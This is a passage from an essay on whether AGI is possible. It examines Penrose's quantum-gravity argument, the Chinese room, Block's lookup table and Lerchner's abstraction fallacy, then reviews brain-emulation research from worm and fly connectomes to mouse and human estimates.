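If people do something that no program can do, and their brains obey the laws of physics, those laws must include something non-computable. Penrose accepted this and looked for a place where the non-computable element might enter. Aaronson admires him for it, saying that almost no other AI sceptic has proposed a physical property that would make a brain different in kind from a computer.

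Physicists call a combination of quantum states, such as a particle's being here and being there, a superposition. A measurement always finds the particle in one place. Penrose thinks that superpositions collapse by themselves, without a measurement, because of gravity. A mass in two places at once would bend space-time in two ways at once, and he argues that this is unstable. His estimate of how long it lasts is

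τ ≈ ħ / *E*

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. An electron's superposition would last practically for ever, while a cat's would vanish almost immediately.

Penrose also conjectures that the selection among the states is neither random nor computable. His case against computers depends on this, since a program with a source of random numbers could imitate a random selection. This conjecture is also the most speculative part of his case. He wrote that the theory "has yet to be discovered" and that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable were far from conclusive. In a closely related theory developed by other physicists, collapse is entirely random.

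The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help give cells their shape and carry material inside them. He and Penrose proposed that the proteins in many microtubules enter a shared superposition, and that its collapse changes the strengths of connections between thousands of neurons at once. The theory is called Orchestrated Objective Reduction, or Orch-OR, because something must organise the collapses if they are to affect conscious choices, as Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* explains.

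The main physical objection is that the brain is warm and wet. Surrounding molecules and ions interact with a superposition and quickly destroy its distinctive effects, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that decoherence would take about 10^-13 seconds in a microtubule and as little as 10^-20 seconds in a firing neuron. The brain processes relevant to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so on his figures a superposition in a microtubule would end at least ten billion times too soon to affect them.

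Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. Using their own assumptions about how far apart the superposed states are and how charges behave inside a cell, they calculated decoherence times of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. This greatly narrows the gap, but even the longer time is only a tenth of a millisecond, and Orch-OR requires superpositions that last tens of milliseconds. Hagan and his colleagues suggested that ordered water around the microtubules and a steady supply of energy could protect the superpositions for longer. That may be physically possible, but their calculation does not show that the brain provides this protection.

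Even good evidence of quantum effects in microtubules would not be enough to support Penrose's conclusion about computers. Penrose considered a model in which microtubules emit coordinated light, somewhat like a laser, and judged that this effect was probably not the kind he needed. A long-lasting superposition would be closer, but if it obeyed ordinary quantum theory, a quantum computer could simulate it, and so could an ordinary computer given enough time. His conclusion requires new physics that departs from quantum theory in a non-computable way, and it requires the brain to use that physics. Neither claim has direct experimental support, and the argument from Gödel is too weak to make up for that.

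### Undecidability and the simulation of the universe

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) apply Gödel's theorem to physics as a whole. They treat a complete theory of quantum gravity as a formal system. If it is consistent and includes arithmetic, some true statements will be unprovable in it, and they suggest that these include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that nature must have a non-algorithmic layer that determines such facts, and that the universe cannot be a simulation because a computer would leave this layer out. If they are right, Deutsch's principle is false.

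Physicists have found undecidable problems. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every possible quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that undecidability limits what one can prove about a system, not whether a computer can run it. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. No algorithm can answer every question about what a pattern will eventually do, yet any laptop can calculate the pattern step by step. A simulation of the universe would fail only if some physical process had to settle an undecidable question to take its next step, and Redden sees no evidence of such a process.

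Redden's reply seems right. The result about energy gaps concerns idealised materials of infinite size, and a computer can in principle calculate the energy levels of a finite piece to any accuracy. Faizal and colleagues also cite Lucas and Penrose as having shown that human understanding goes beyond algorithms, so their argument can't independently support that claim.

### If Penrose were right

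A proof that Penrose was right would rule out AGI on digital computers, including trained neural networks and brain emulations that run as ordinary programs. It would leave open Chalmers's alternative, a device that uses the same physical processes as the brain. Penrose accepts this possibility. He said in an interview with Patel (*The ascendancy of man*, 1995) that if people knew how to harness this physics, they could in principle build a "genuinely intelligent" device, perhaps a non-biological one.

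Lucas similarly conceded that a sufficiently complex construction of valves and relays might stop being predictable from its parts and begin to have a mind of its own. He would not have called it a machine, but people would still have built it.

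## Would a simulated intelligence be intelligent?

Lucas and Penrose argued that people can do something no computer can. The American philosopher John Searle, in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", allowed that a computer might one day behave exactly as if it understood a language, but argued that it would still understand nothing. He pointed out that no one expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

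### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle was right that a simulated storm soaks no one, because a storm soaks people with water and the simulation produces only numbers. But some activities consist of producing the right information. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 really does add them, and its answer, 42, is as good as the calculator's. Similarly, a simulated chess player makes real moves and can win real games.

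A rough test is whether the result would still be useful if someone wrote it down and posted it. Translations, diagnoses and mathematical proofs pass this test, as does most cognitive work, but rain does not. Surgery also fails because a surgeon has to move things, but a program that chose the right movements could control a robot.

If intelligence is defined by the work it does, it belongs in the same category as calculation. The computer scientist Drew McDermott took this view of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Searle would have answered that good moves don't show that the machine understands chess.

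### The Chinese room

His argument for this is a thought experiment:

1. Suppose that a program converses in written Chinese so well that nobody can tell it from a native speaker.
2. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with an English version of the program, along with pencils, paper and filing cabinets.
3. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He identifies the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes out other characters, which are good answers.
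4. He does not understand a word of the conversation.
5. A computer running the program does only what he does, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. A program specifies how to manipulate symbols by their form, and he held that no amount of such manipulation gives the symbols meaning.

The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and the filing cabinets. The whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a brain can understand Chinese when none of its neurons does. Searle responded that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

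This response is weaker than it looks. If someone asked the man in Chinese what the conversation was about, he would give a correct and detailed answer, even though he would have no idea if asked in English. Defenders of the systems reply say that his head now contains two sets of mental abilities with little access to each other, much as one computer can run two programs. His report that he doesn't understand Chinese is evidence about only one of these sets.

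The thought experiment also involves a scenario far outside our experience. If the program needed 10^14 operations for each second of thought, which is the low estimate for a brain, a person doing one operation a second would take about three million years to simulate that second. Our sense that nothing in the room understands may come from picturing a man with a phrase book. This is a reason not to rely much on the intuition, though it doesn't prove that the system understands.

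According to the robot reply, the program lacks understanding because it has no contact with the things its words refer to. A computer that controlled a robot with cameras and arms could connect the Chinese word for "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle answered that this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He also argued that the robot would make no difference. Some of the symbols he received in the room might come from a camera, and some he passed out might move an arm, but he would not know this and would still only be following instructions.

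Searle said the same about a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with each connection standing for a synapse (a junction between neurons). The pipes would produce the right answers, but he thought neither they nor the man would understand Chinese. If Searle was right, Deutsch's argument that a computer could simulate a brain would show only that a computer could behave like one.

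Searle granted that a program could produce intelligent behaviour. He distinguished "strong AI", the view that the right program would have a mind, from "weak AI", the view that it would only be a useful model of one, and he attacked only strong AI. He also accepted that machines can think, because he regarded people as biological machines. He thought an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but that it could not get those powers just by running a program.

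### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block described a different machine in 1981, to show that right behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of a certain length and keep those in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

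This machine would pass Turing's test for as long as its stored conversations lasted. If the judge taught it a new card game, it would print the moves of someone who had learned the game, without ever working anything out. Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence it showed was its programmers'.

Many people who doubt the Chinese room argument accept this example. The program in Searle's room might do something complicated enough to count as thinking, but we know that Block's machine only looks things up. Ma and Kanai (2026) make the same point about consciousness in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, arguing that a lookup table and a neural network can give the same outputs and still differ radically inside. If intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers, correct answers alone can't guarantee that the system is intelligent.

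The table's size limits what follows from this. At five characters a second, an hour's conversation has 18,000 characters. With 30 symbols to choose from, the number of possible conversations is

30^18,000 ≈ 10^26,588

because 18,000 × log₁₀ 30 ≈ 26,588. Leaving out the nonsense doesn't help much. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. On that figure there would still be about 2^18,000, or 10^5,400, sensible conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

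Nobody could build the table of answers in Block's example. A machine of realistic size that talks sensibly for an hour, about whatever the judge chooses, has to construct most of its answers from a much smaller store of information. It needs methods that work for many questions, including ones its makers never thought of, and this is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Block's example shows that intelligent behaviour and intelligence differ, but the behaviour is still strong evidence of intelligence in any machine that could exist.

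A narrow test provides weaker evidence. A machine can easily store the answers to a thousand exam questions, so a perfect score on them would show little about its ability, and testers would need to ask new questions.

### Simulated and synthetic diamonds

The philosopher John Haugeland used diamonds to explain the difference between simulated and synthetic intelligence. A simulated diamond, such as one made of glass, only looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a laboratory, but it is a real diamond because it has the same carbon crystal structure as a natural one. Haugeland thought the goal of AI research was synthetic intelligence, meaning real intelligence made by people.

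A chemist can tell a diamond from glass because there is an agreed account of what makes something a diamond. There is no such account for intelligence. If intelligence consists in abilities, a machine with those abilities is intelligent, whatever its parts. If it also requires a certain kind of internal process, Block's table only imitates intelligence, and other machines have to be examined case by case. Searle holds that every computer only imitates intelligence unless its hardware happens to have the brain's causal powers.

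The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that this kind of dispute was largely about words. A chemically perfect copy of a Château Latour is still a fake, because a wine's origin is part of what its name means, but vodka is real vodka no matter who made it. People could adopt either convention for "intelligence" without changing what a machine can do.

### Replacing neurons one by one

A thought experiment about gradual replacement supports the view that the material doesn't matter. NDTV reported a version by Stephen Law, a philosopher at Oxford. Over a year, tiny artificial devices replace all the neurons in your brain, one at a time, and each device performs exactly the same function as the neuron it replaces. Law compares this to replacing a car's carburettor, which can be made of anything as long as it delivers petrol and air to the engine.

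After the first replacement, every other neuron receives the same signals as before, so your muscles do too, and your behaviour stays the same. This is also true after each later replacement, so you can still do your job after the last one, when your brain is a machine.

Law's conclusion about consciousness also depends on his view that there is no obvious reason why consciousness should fade while everything else stays the same. Chalmers had used a similar case in 1996 to argue that a system with the same fine-grained organisation as a brain would have the same experiences. Critics reply that consciousness might depend on something in living cells that the devices don't reproduce.

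Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that a neuron is a living cell that also belongs to a network of chemical and hormonal signals, and that a chip copying only its electrical firing would leave all this out. But if those signals affect what a person does, a chip that ignores them doesn't perform the neuron's function, and the thought experiment requires a better device. If they don't affect what a person does, leaving them out removes no ability. Either way, the conclusion about behaviour stands. The thought experiment can't show, however, that anyone could make such devices.

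### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

Lerchner's (2026) main argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* is that computation cannot produce consciousness, because a physical process is not a computation until a conscious being interprets it as one.

He starts from the standard definition of what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. Suppose that the system goes from physical state *p* to *p*′, and that the computation goes from abstract state *A* to *A*′. The system carries out the computation if there is a mapping *f* such that

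*f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p*′) = *A*′

In a calculator, *p* might be a pattern of voltages and *A* the number 17. Lerchner then argues:

1. Abstract states such as "17" or "red" are concepts, and concepts exist only in beings that have formed them from experience.
2. Nothing in the voltages determines the mapping. A conscious agent, which he calls a mapmaker, has to decide which ranges of voltage count as which symbols.
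3. Computation therefore depends on consciousness, so it can't be what produces consciousness.

To support the second step, he imagines a device that runs through a fixed sequence of voltages. One person could read the sequence as a melody, another as the same melody backwards and a third as stock-market prices. He argues that nothing in the physics makes any one of these readings more correct than the others.

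Lerchner's version of the storm objection is that a graphics chip simulating photosynthesis never makes any glucose. Like Searle, he thinks adding a robot body would not help, because sensors only turn the world into more symbols. He doesn't think consciousness requires biology, and allows that an artificial system with the right physical constitution might be conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which sides with him, calls this a significant concession to the spirit of the view he rejects.

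Ma and Kanai accept that labels depend on an observer but deny that everything about a computation does. Engineers choose to call a certain voltage "1", but whether that voltage opens the next gate in the circuit is a fact about the circuit. They also point out that a single sequence of voltages is a poor example, because a real computer would have done different things if its inputs had been different. This rules out many readings that fit one sequence by luck. For instance, someone might read one run of a calculator as a list of share prices, but that reading would not predict what happens when a user presses another key. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, defends a similar view of computational models in psychology. A model of how an organism detects edges, for example, is meant to describe the real causal organisation that gives the organism this ability.

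These replies seriously weaken the second step, and the first is also doubtful. Lerchner says that when a program groups similar data, the group is not a concept unless some experience lies behind it. Someone who thinks that a computer could be conscious, or that concepts don't need consciousness, has no reason to accept this. He also relies on a contestable theory of meaning, according to a published rebuttal described in IBTimes UK's *DeepMind Scientist's Paper Claims AI Can Simulate Consciousness*. None of this shows that computers can be conscious. Ma and Kanai claim only that Lerchner's kind of argument doesn't rule it out.

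Even if Lerchner is right, his argument is about consciousness, not capability. He expects highly capable AGI and describes it as a "highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool". He holds that voltages alone determine what a computer does next, whatever its symbols mean. If so, a lack of meaning can't make the computer less capable.

### Which definitions of AGI do these arguments affect?

Several other prominent sceptics about machine consciousness make the same distinction between consciousness and ability. Block and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi wrote in *Nature* in 2026 that computations are "clearly sufficient to produce forms of intelligence" but may not be sufficient for consciousness (quoted in Science and Culture's *Common Sense from a Prestige Science Journal?*, 2026). The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks consciousness requires a particular kind of rhythmic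 brain activity, told Nautilus that AI systems can be "cognitively extraordinary" without the beginnings of an inner life (*Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?*, 2026).

In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) doubts that intelligence and consciousness can be separated so cleanly. He objects that the *Nature* article counts anything a system does as intelligence, so no ability could ever be evidence of consciousness. He also finds it arbitrary to suppose that only consciousness might depend on neglected details of biology, when planning and imagination might too. If they do, a machine that lacked those details could be less capable. But this would be a discovery about what planning requires, and Fleming thinks it is far from clear that computers would be unable to reproduce the missing functions.

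How much these arguments matter for AGI therefore depends on its definition. If AGI is a machine that can do people's cognitive work, the Chinese room and Lerchner's argument do not rule it out, since both are compatible with a machine doing that work. Block's table would also meet this definition, if anyone could build it.

Some people would add that an AGI must reach its answers by reasoning. That requirement excludes Block's lookup table, but not a brain emulation or a neural network that solves new problems by general methods.

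If the definition of AGI also requires consciousness, or understanding in Searle's sense, then Searle's and Lerchner's arguments apply directly. If either is right, no machine could meet that definition merely by running a program, no matter how well it did an accountant's job. A machine with the right physical make-up still might.

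## What would we need to know to copy a human brain?

The most direct way to make a program that responds as a human brain does would be to copy a working brain. We would need to know what the brain's parts are, how they connect and how each one responds to its inputs, in enough detail for the copy to work, but we would not need a theory of intelligence.

Nobody yet knows how much detail we would need to copy a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed what researchers have learned from worms, fish, flies, mice and people. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

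### Recording, mapping and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building a model from both kinds of data.

Researchers record brain activity in living animals. Most neurons signal to each other with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Electrodes can time individual spikes precisely but reach only a few thousand neurons at once. In calcium imaging, researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film the brain through a microscope. They have filmed about a million neurons at once in a mouse this way, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike.

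Mapping a brain requires that it be dead. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as joining two neurons into one or splitting one neuron into two. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. The average cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

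To build the model, researchers write an equation for each neuron, use the map to connect the equations, and adjust the remaining numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings. They can then test it on recordings they held back, or connect it to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

### A simple equation for a neuron

The usual starting point is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

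τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *RI*

Here *V* is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, *V*₀ is its value at rest, *I* is the current arriving from other neurons and *R* is the membrane's resistance. The term −(*V* − *V*₀) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the time constant τ sets how quickly this happens. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and *V* drops back. The spike then raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it reaches, depending on whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

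Suppose a neuron rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45 and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady input with *RI* = 5 millivolts never makes it fire, because the leak cancels the input once the voltage reaches −47. With *RI* = 10 millivolts, the voltage reaches the threshold after about 24 milliseconds, so the neuron fires roughly 40 times a second.

Simple models treat a neuron as a single point. Real neurons have long branches, and inputs to different branches can interact. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let ions through its membrane, but they need many more measurements.

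The equation also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Eve Marder showed in lobster nerve cells that these chemicals can make the same network produce quite different behaviour, a finding mentioned in an article on fly emulation in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant. A wiring diagram doesn't show which of these chemicals are active at a given moment.

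A connectome also omits plasticity, the way connections change with experience. It records the connections at the moment of death, but not the rules by which they were changing. Those rules matter especially for AGI, which has to keep learning. A copy with fixed connections might be able to use everything the original brain had learned but be unable to form new lasting memories, like a person with severe amnesia.

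Glia, the brain cells that aren't neurons, are missing too. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which one type of glial cell changed its activity in coordination with neurons when mice recalled a frightening experience.

Some of these details may turn out to be unnecessary. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle this, and they recommend collecting every kind of data on a few small animals to find out which kinds matter.

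### Why nobody has emulated a worm

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. Its first connectome appeared in 1986, after 15 years of work tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. Critics of brain emulation often point out that, forty years later, there is still no faithful emulation of the worm.

The map doesn't contain enough information. Computing power isn't the problem, because an ordinary home computer could run the model. Many of the worm's neurons use smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of them. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that carry signals between cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them. In one experiment, researchers stimulated individual neurons and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons.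 Signals often took different routes from those predicted from the map, because neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses.

The most complete attempt so far is BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that connects 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body. Its designers checked five representative neurons against electrical measurements and used those five to infer the properties of the rest. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards food. It does little else, while a real worm also sleeps, learns to avoid harmful smells and changes how it searches when its food disappears.

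The worm therefore shows that a connectome alone is not enough. Most of the missing information has never been collected, so the worm doesn't show that it is unobtainable. Schons, who led the project that produced the 2025 report, notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that even the best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons. This is partly because a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current software can follow. In this respect, a worm is harder to record than some much larger animals.

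More data would probably help. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predictions about nine times longer would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, which would be a large but otherwise ordinary experiment. They base this estimate on how quickly the errors shrank as the data grew.

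### What a fly's wiring can predict

The fruit fly is a better test of how much a connectome can reveal. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses in an adult female's brain. Correcting errors made by the software that traced the neurons took 33 person-years.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned 127,400 of these neurons into a leaky integrate-and-fire model. The map showed which neurons were connected and how many synapses each connection had. Machine-learning software had predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and the model used these predictions to set whether a neuron excited or inhibited the neurons it connected to. Everything else was assumed: all the neurons had the same threshold, resistance and time constant, with values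 taken from earlier studies, and none fired without stimulation.

The team adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse on the next neuron's voltage. They set it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, so the model appeared to reproduce a complete path from sensation to movement.

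This response was weak evidence because the team had tuned the model to produce it. In a more informative control experiment, they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, and sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the real map.

They then tested the model's predictions on living flies. They chose 106 types of neuron without relying on those predictions and activated each type using optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to light. The model had predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and ten of these did make flies extend the proboscis. Four of the other 95 types also did, which the model had not predicted.

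The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but a model that always predicted "no movement" would have been right about 92. The ten correct predictions of movement out of 11 are much better evidence, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect.

The model's wrong predictions also helped show what it leaves out. A type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted that it wouldn't. Phantom seems to release the movement by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because all its neurons are silent at rest, so the second neuron has no activity for Phantom to suppress. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that these neurons need to make neuropeptides, feeding changed in the same way as when they silenced the neurons. This suggests that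 Usnea depends on neuropeptide signals, which the model doesn't include.

Across all their tests, 91 per cent of 164 predictions matched the experiments. The predictions concerned feeding and antenna cleaning, so we can infer little from them about flight, courtship or learning. Even so, such a crude model worked surprisingly well. This result suggests that at least some behaviour depends mostly on the wiring, although Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, cautions that this is truer of flies than of mammals, whose cortex relies more on learning.

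### A fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself, turned towards a smell and ate. The company said it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

Eon had combined existing parts: the FlyWire map, Shiu's model, a separate model of the fly's vision, an open-source model of its body and a physics simulator. The new part was a loop in which the body's senses stimulated the model brain, the brain moved the body, and the movement changed what the body sensed.

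The weak point was the link between brain and body. The motor neurons that control a fly's legs are in its ventral nerve cord, roughly equivalent to a spinal cord, but the FlyWire map covers only the brain. Nobody had also measured how activity in the mapped neurons becomes force at each joint. According to Troitsky Variant, Eon's engineers designed this conversion themselves and partly trained it. By mid-October 2026, the company had described its work in blog posts and videos but not in a peer-reviewed paper.

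A newer map fills part of this gap. In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the ventral nerve cord. It contains 166,700 neurons. People soon used it to make virtual flies that seemed to play video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that most of these demonstrations did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said he had trained it heavily on one song and that it couldn't play others. Mineault says "the connectome is beside the point" in the projects that trained a flexible program on top of it or changed the strengths of the connectome's own connections during training.

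### The digital sphinx

An experiment at the University of Washington shows how misleading realistic movement can be. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he, Bingni Brunton and two colleagues connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a model of the fly's body. Signals from the fly's senses went into the worm's network, and a separate artificial neural network turned the output of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The researchers trained this second network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for making the body move like a real fly's.

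The result walked like a fly, with realistic joint movements and coordination between its six legs. But a worm has no legs, and it has fewer neurons in its whole body than a fly has motor neurons controlling its legs. The worm's connectome only supplied varied signals, which the trained network learned to turn into a walk. Tuthill calls the creature "biologically meaningless". Reviewers for the journal *eLife* judged the evidence for this basic point solid, though they asked for more analysis and a fuller description of the methods.

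The experiment means that a video of a walking fly is very weak evidence that the brain model behind it is accurate, though it doesn't prove that Eon's fly works in the same way. A better test is to change the part that is supposed to produce the behavior and see whether the behavior changes. The response to sugar almost disappeared when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the fly's connections, but the fly in the Tuthill team's experiment still walked after they replaced its brain with that of a different animal.

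A trained model can still tell us about a real brain. Another group built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, kept the measured connections fixed and trained the neurons' unknown properties so that the model could detect motion. The trained model then predicted the activity of real neurons, which the group had not used in training, and its predictions agreed with about 25 independent studies. Its accuracy depended strongly on having the right connections.

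Internal resemblance to a human brain is the main reason to expect that a copied brain would have general intelligence, even though an AGI need not resemble a brain inside. If a model works for the same reasons as a person's brain, we can expect it to do tasks nobody has tested it on. If a trained add-on produces its behaviour, as in the sphinx, success at one task gives little reason to expect success at another. The machine might still be an AGI, but we would have to test it on many different kinds of work to find out, as with any other AI system.

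### From flies to mice and people

The table shows how far each part of the work has progressed. The hardware estimates are for simple models.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped synapse by synapse | Recorded at single-neuron level | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Whole nervous system, in several animals | About half the neurons | Home computer |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Roughly the top third of the brain | One graphics processor |
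| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | About a million neurons | About 20 graphics processors |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Tiny samples from patients | About 20,000 graphics processors |

No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while detecting every spike. Researchers have come closest with zebrafish larvae, whose brains are transparent. They have filmed about 80 per cent of a larva's brain, but typically took only a few pictures per second.

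Estimates of the computing power needed are rough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10^14 operations per second, while Schons gives a figure 50 to 100 times higher. They agree that the simulation would need one to two terabytes of memory, more than any single graphics processor has. For a human brain, Schons estimates about 10^19 operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. The main hardware problem would be moving data between processors fast enough. Such a system would be expensive, but companies that train AI systems already run larger clusters than the one Schons describes.

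Two large simulations show that computing power has outpaced data on how brains are wired. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, in which the smallest visible detail was far larger than a single cell, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses. In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Since no one has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, the team had to infer the wiring from databases of cell types and of connections between regions.

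Both show that computers can handle models of this size, but not that the models think or behave like the originals, because most of the numbers needed to make them copies of a particular kind of brain were estimates. Unlike the Fudan model, which was as large as a human brain, the much smaller fly model has made detailed predictions about behaviour that passed tests.

A model of a human brain would need an enormous number of parameters. Schons says that even a simple model of a neuron has between 100 and 10,000. At the higher figure, a model of a mouse brain would have nearly 10^12 parameters, about as many as the largest AI models of 2025, and a model of a human brain would have about a thousand times more. Different combinations of parameters can also produce almost the same activity, so a model may fit every recording and still respond wrongly to something new. To rule out the wrong combinations,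 researchers have to observe the brain at work and also switch particular neurons on or off and measure the effects.

### Mapping costs and recording limits

At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost about $7 billion and a human one more than $8 trillion. The true cost at today's prices would be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and have more branches than flies'. Correcting the software's errors takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours for a mouse neuron.

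In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Human corrections would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks that researchers could do it in about five years for $100 million. He relies on three recent advances:

- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a polymer to as much as 20 times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses.
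- Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of colours, which makes it easier to trace.
- PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, reduces human correction by a factor of about 80.

His figure is optimistic. In the same essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe the barcode method as unproven at scale. But nearly all of the 2023 estimate was for human labour, which software is already replacing. Schons estimates by simple scaling that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. Storage would also be a problem. A cubic millimetre contains 10^15 cubes with sides of 10 nanometres, so storing two bytes per cube for a whole human brain would take more than two billion terabytes.

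Mapping has a great advantage over recording because preserved tissue will still be there if the work takes ten years. A recording has to capture events as they happen, in an animal that must stay alive. The best recording of a million mouse neurons takes two pictures per second. Sampling all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times per second would require collecting data 7,000 times faster. Living tissue also scatters light, so microscopes can image individual neurons only about 1 to 1.5 millimetres deep. This kind of imaging also requires genetic changes that are not an option in people.

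Complete recordings of a human brain may therefore never exist. The alternative is to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then use preserved tissue to infer how human neurons behave. If two neurons with the same shape, proteins and synapses always respond in the same way, a sufficiently detailed map of the brain would make such recordings unnecessary. Human brain emulation depends more on this approach than on faster computers, though Schons calls it speculative and surprisingly little explored.

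People working on brain emulation are fairly hopeful. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish larva, and a few decades for a human brain. Schons forecasts a human emulation in the late 2040s, but says he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the earliest emulations to combine data from many individuals. Such an emulation would be enough for AGI, as long as parts measured in different brains work together.

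### Copying a microprocessor

Neuroscientists may not need to understand how a brain thinks in order to copy it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this kind of understanding on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, as it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. Hobbyists had already photographed the chip, traced its wires and built a working simulation, so Jonas and Kording could record everything that happened in it.

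They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. For example, they disabled one transistor at a time, much as biologists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Some transistors were essential to only one of the games, even though a transistor does a small, general job, such as helping to add two numbers. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded from this result that some transistors were specialized for Donkey Kong. Other methods found patterns in the chip's activity without revealing how it processes information.

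This is a warning to anyone who hopes that enough data will explain intelligence, but the study is more encouraging for emulation. The hobbyists' simulation ran the games correctly because it copied the wiring and the behaviour of the individual transistors. It didn't depend on any of the failed analyses.

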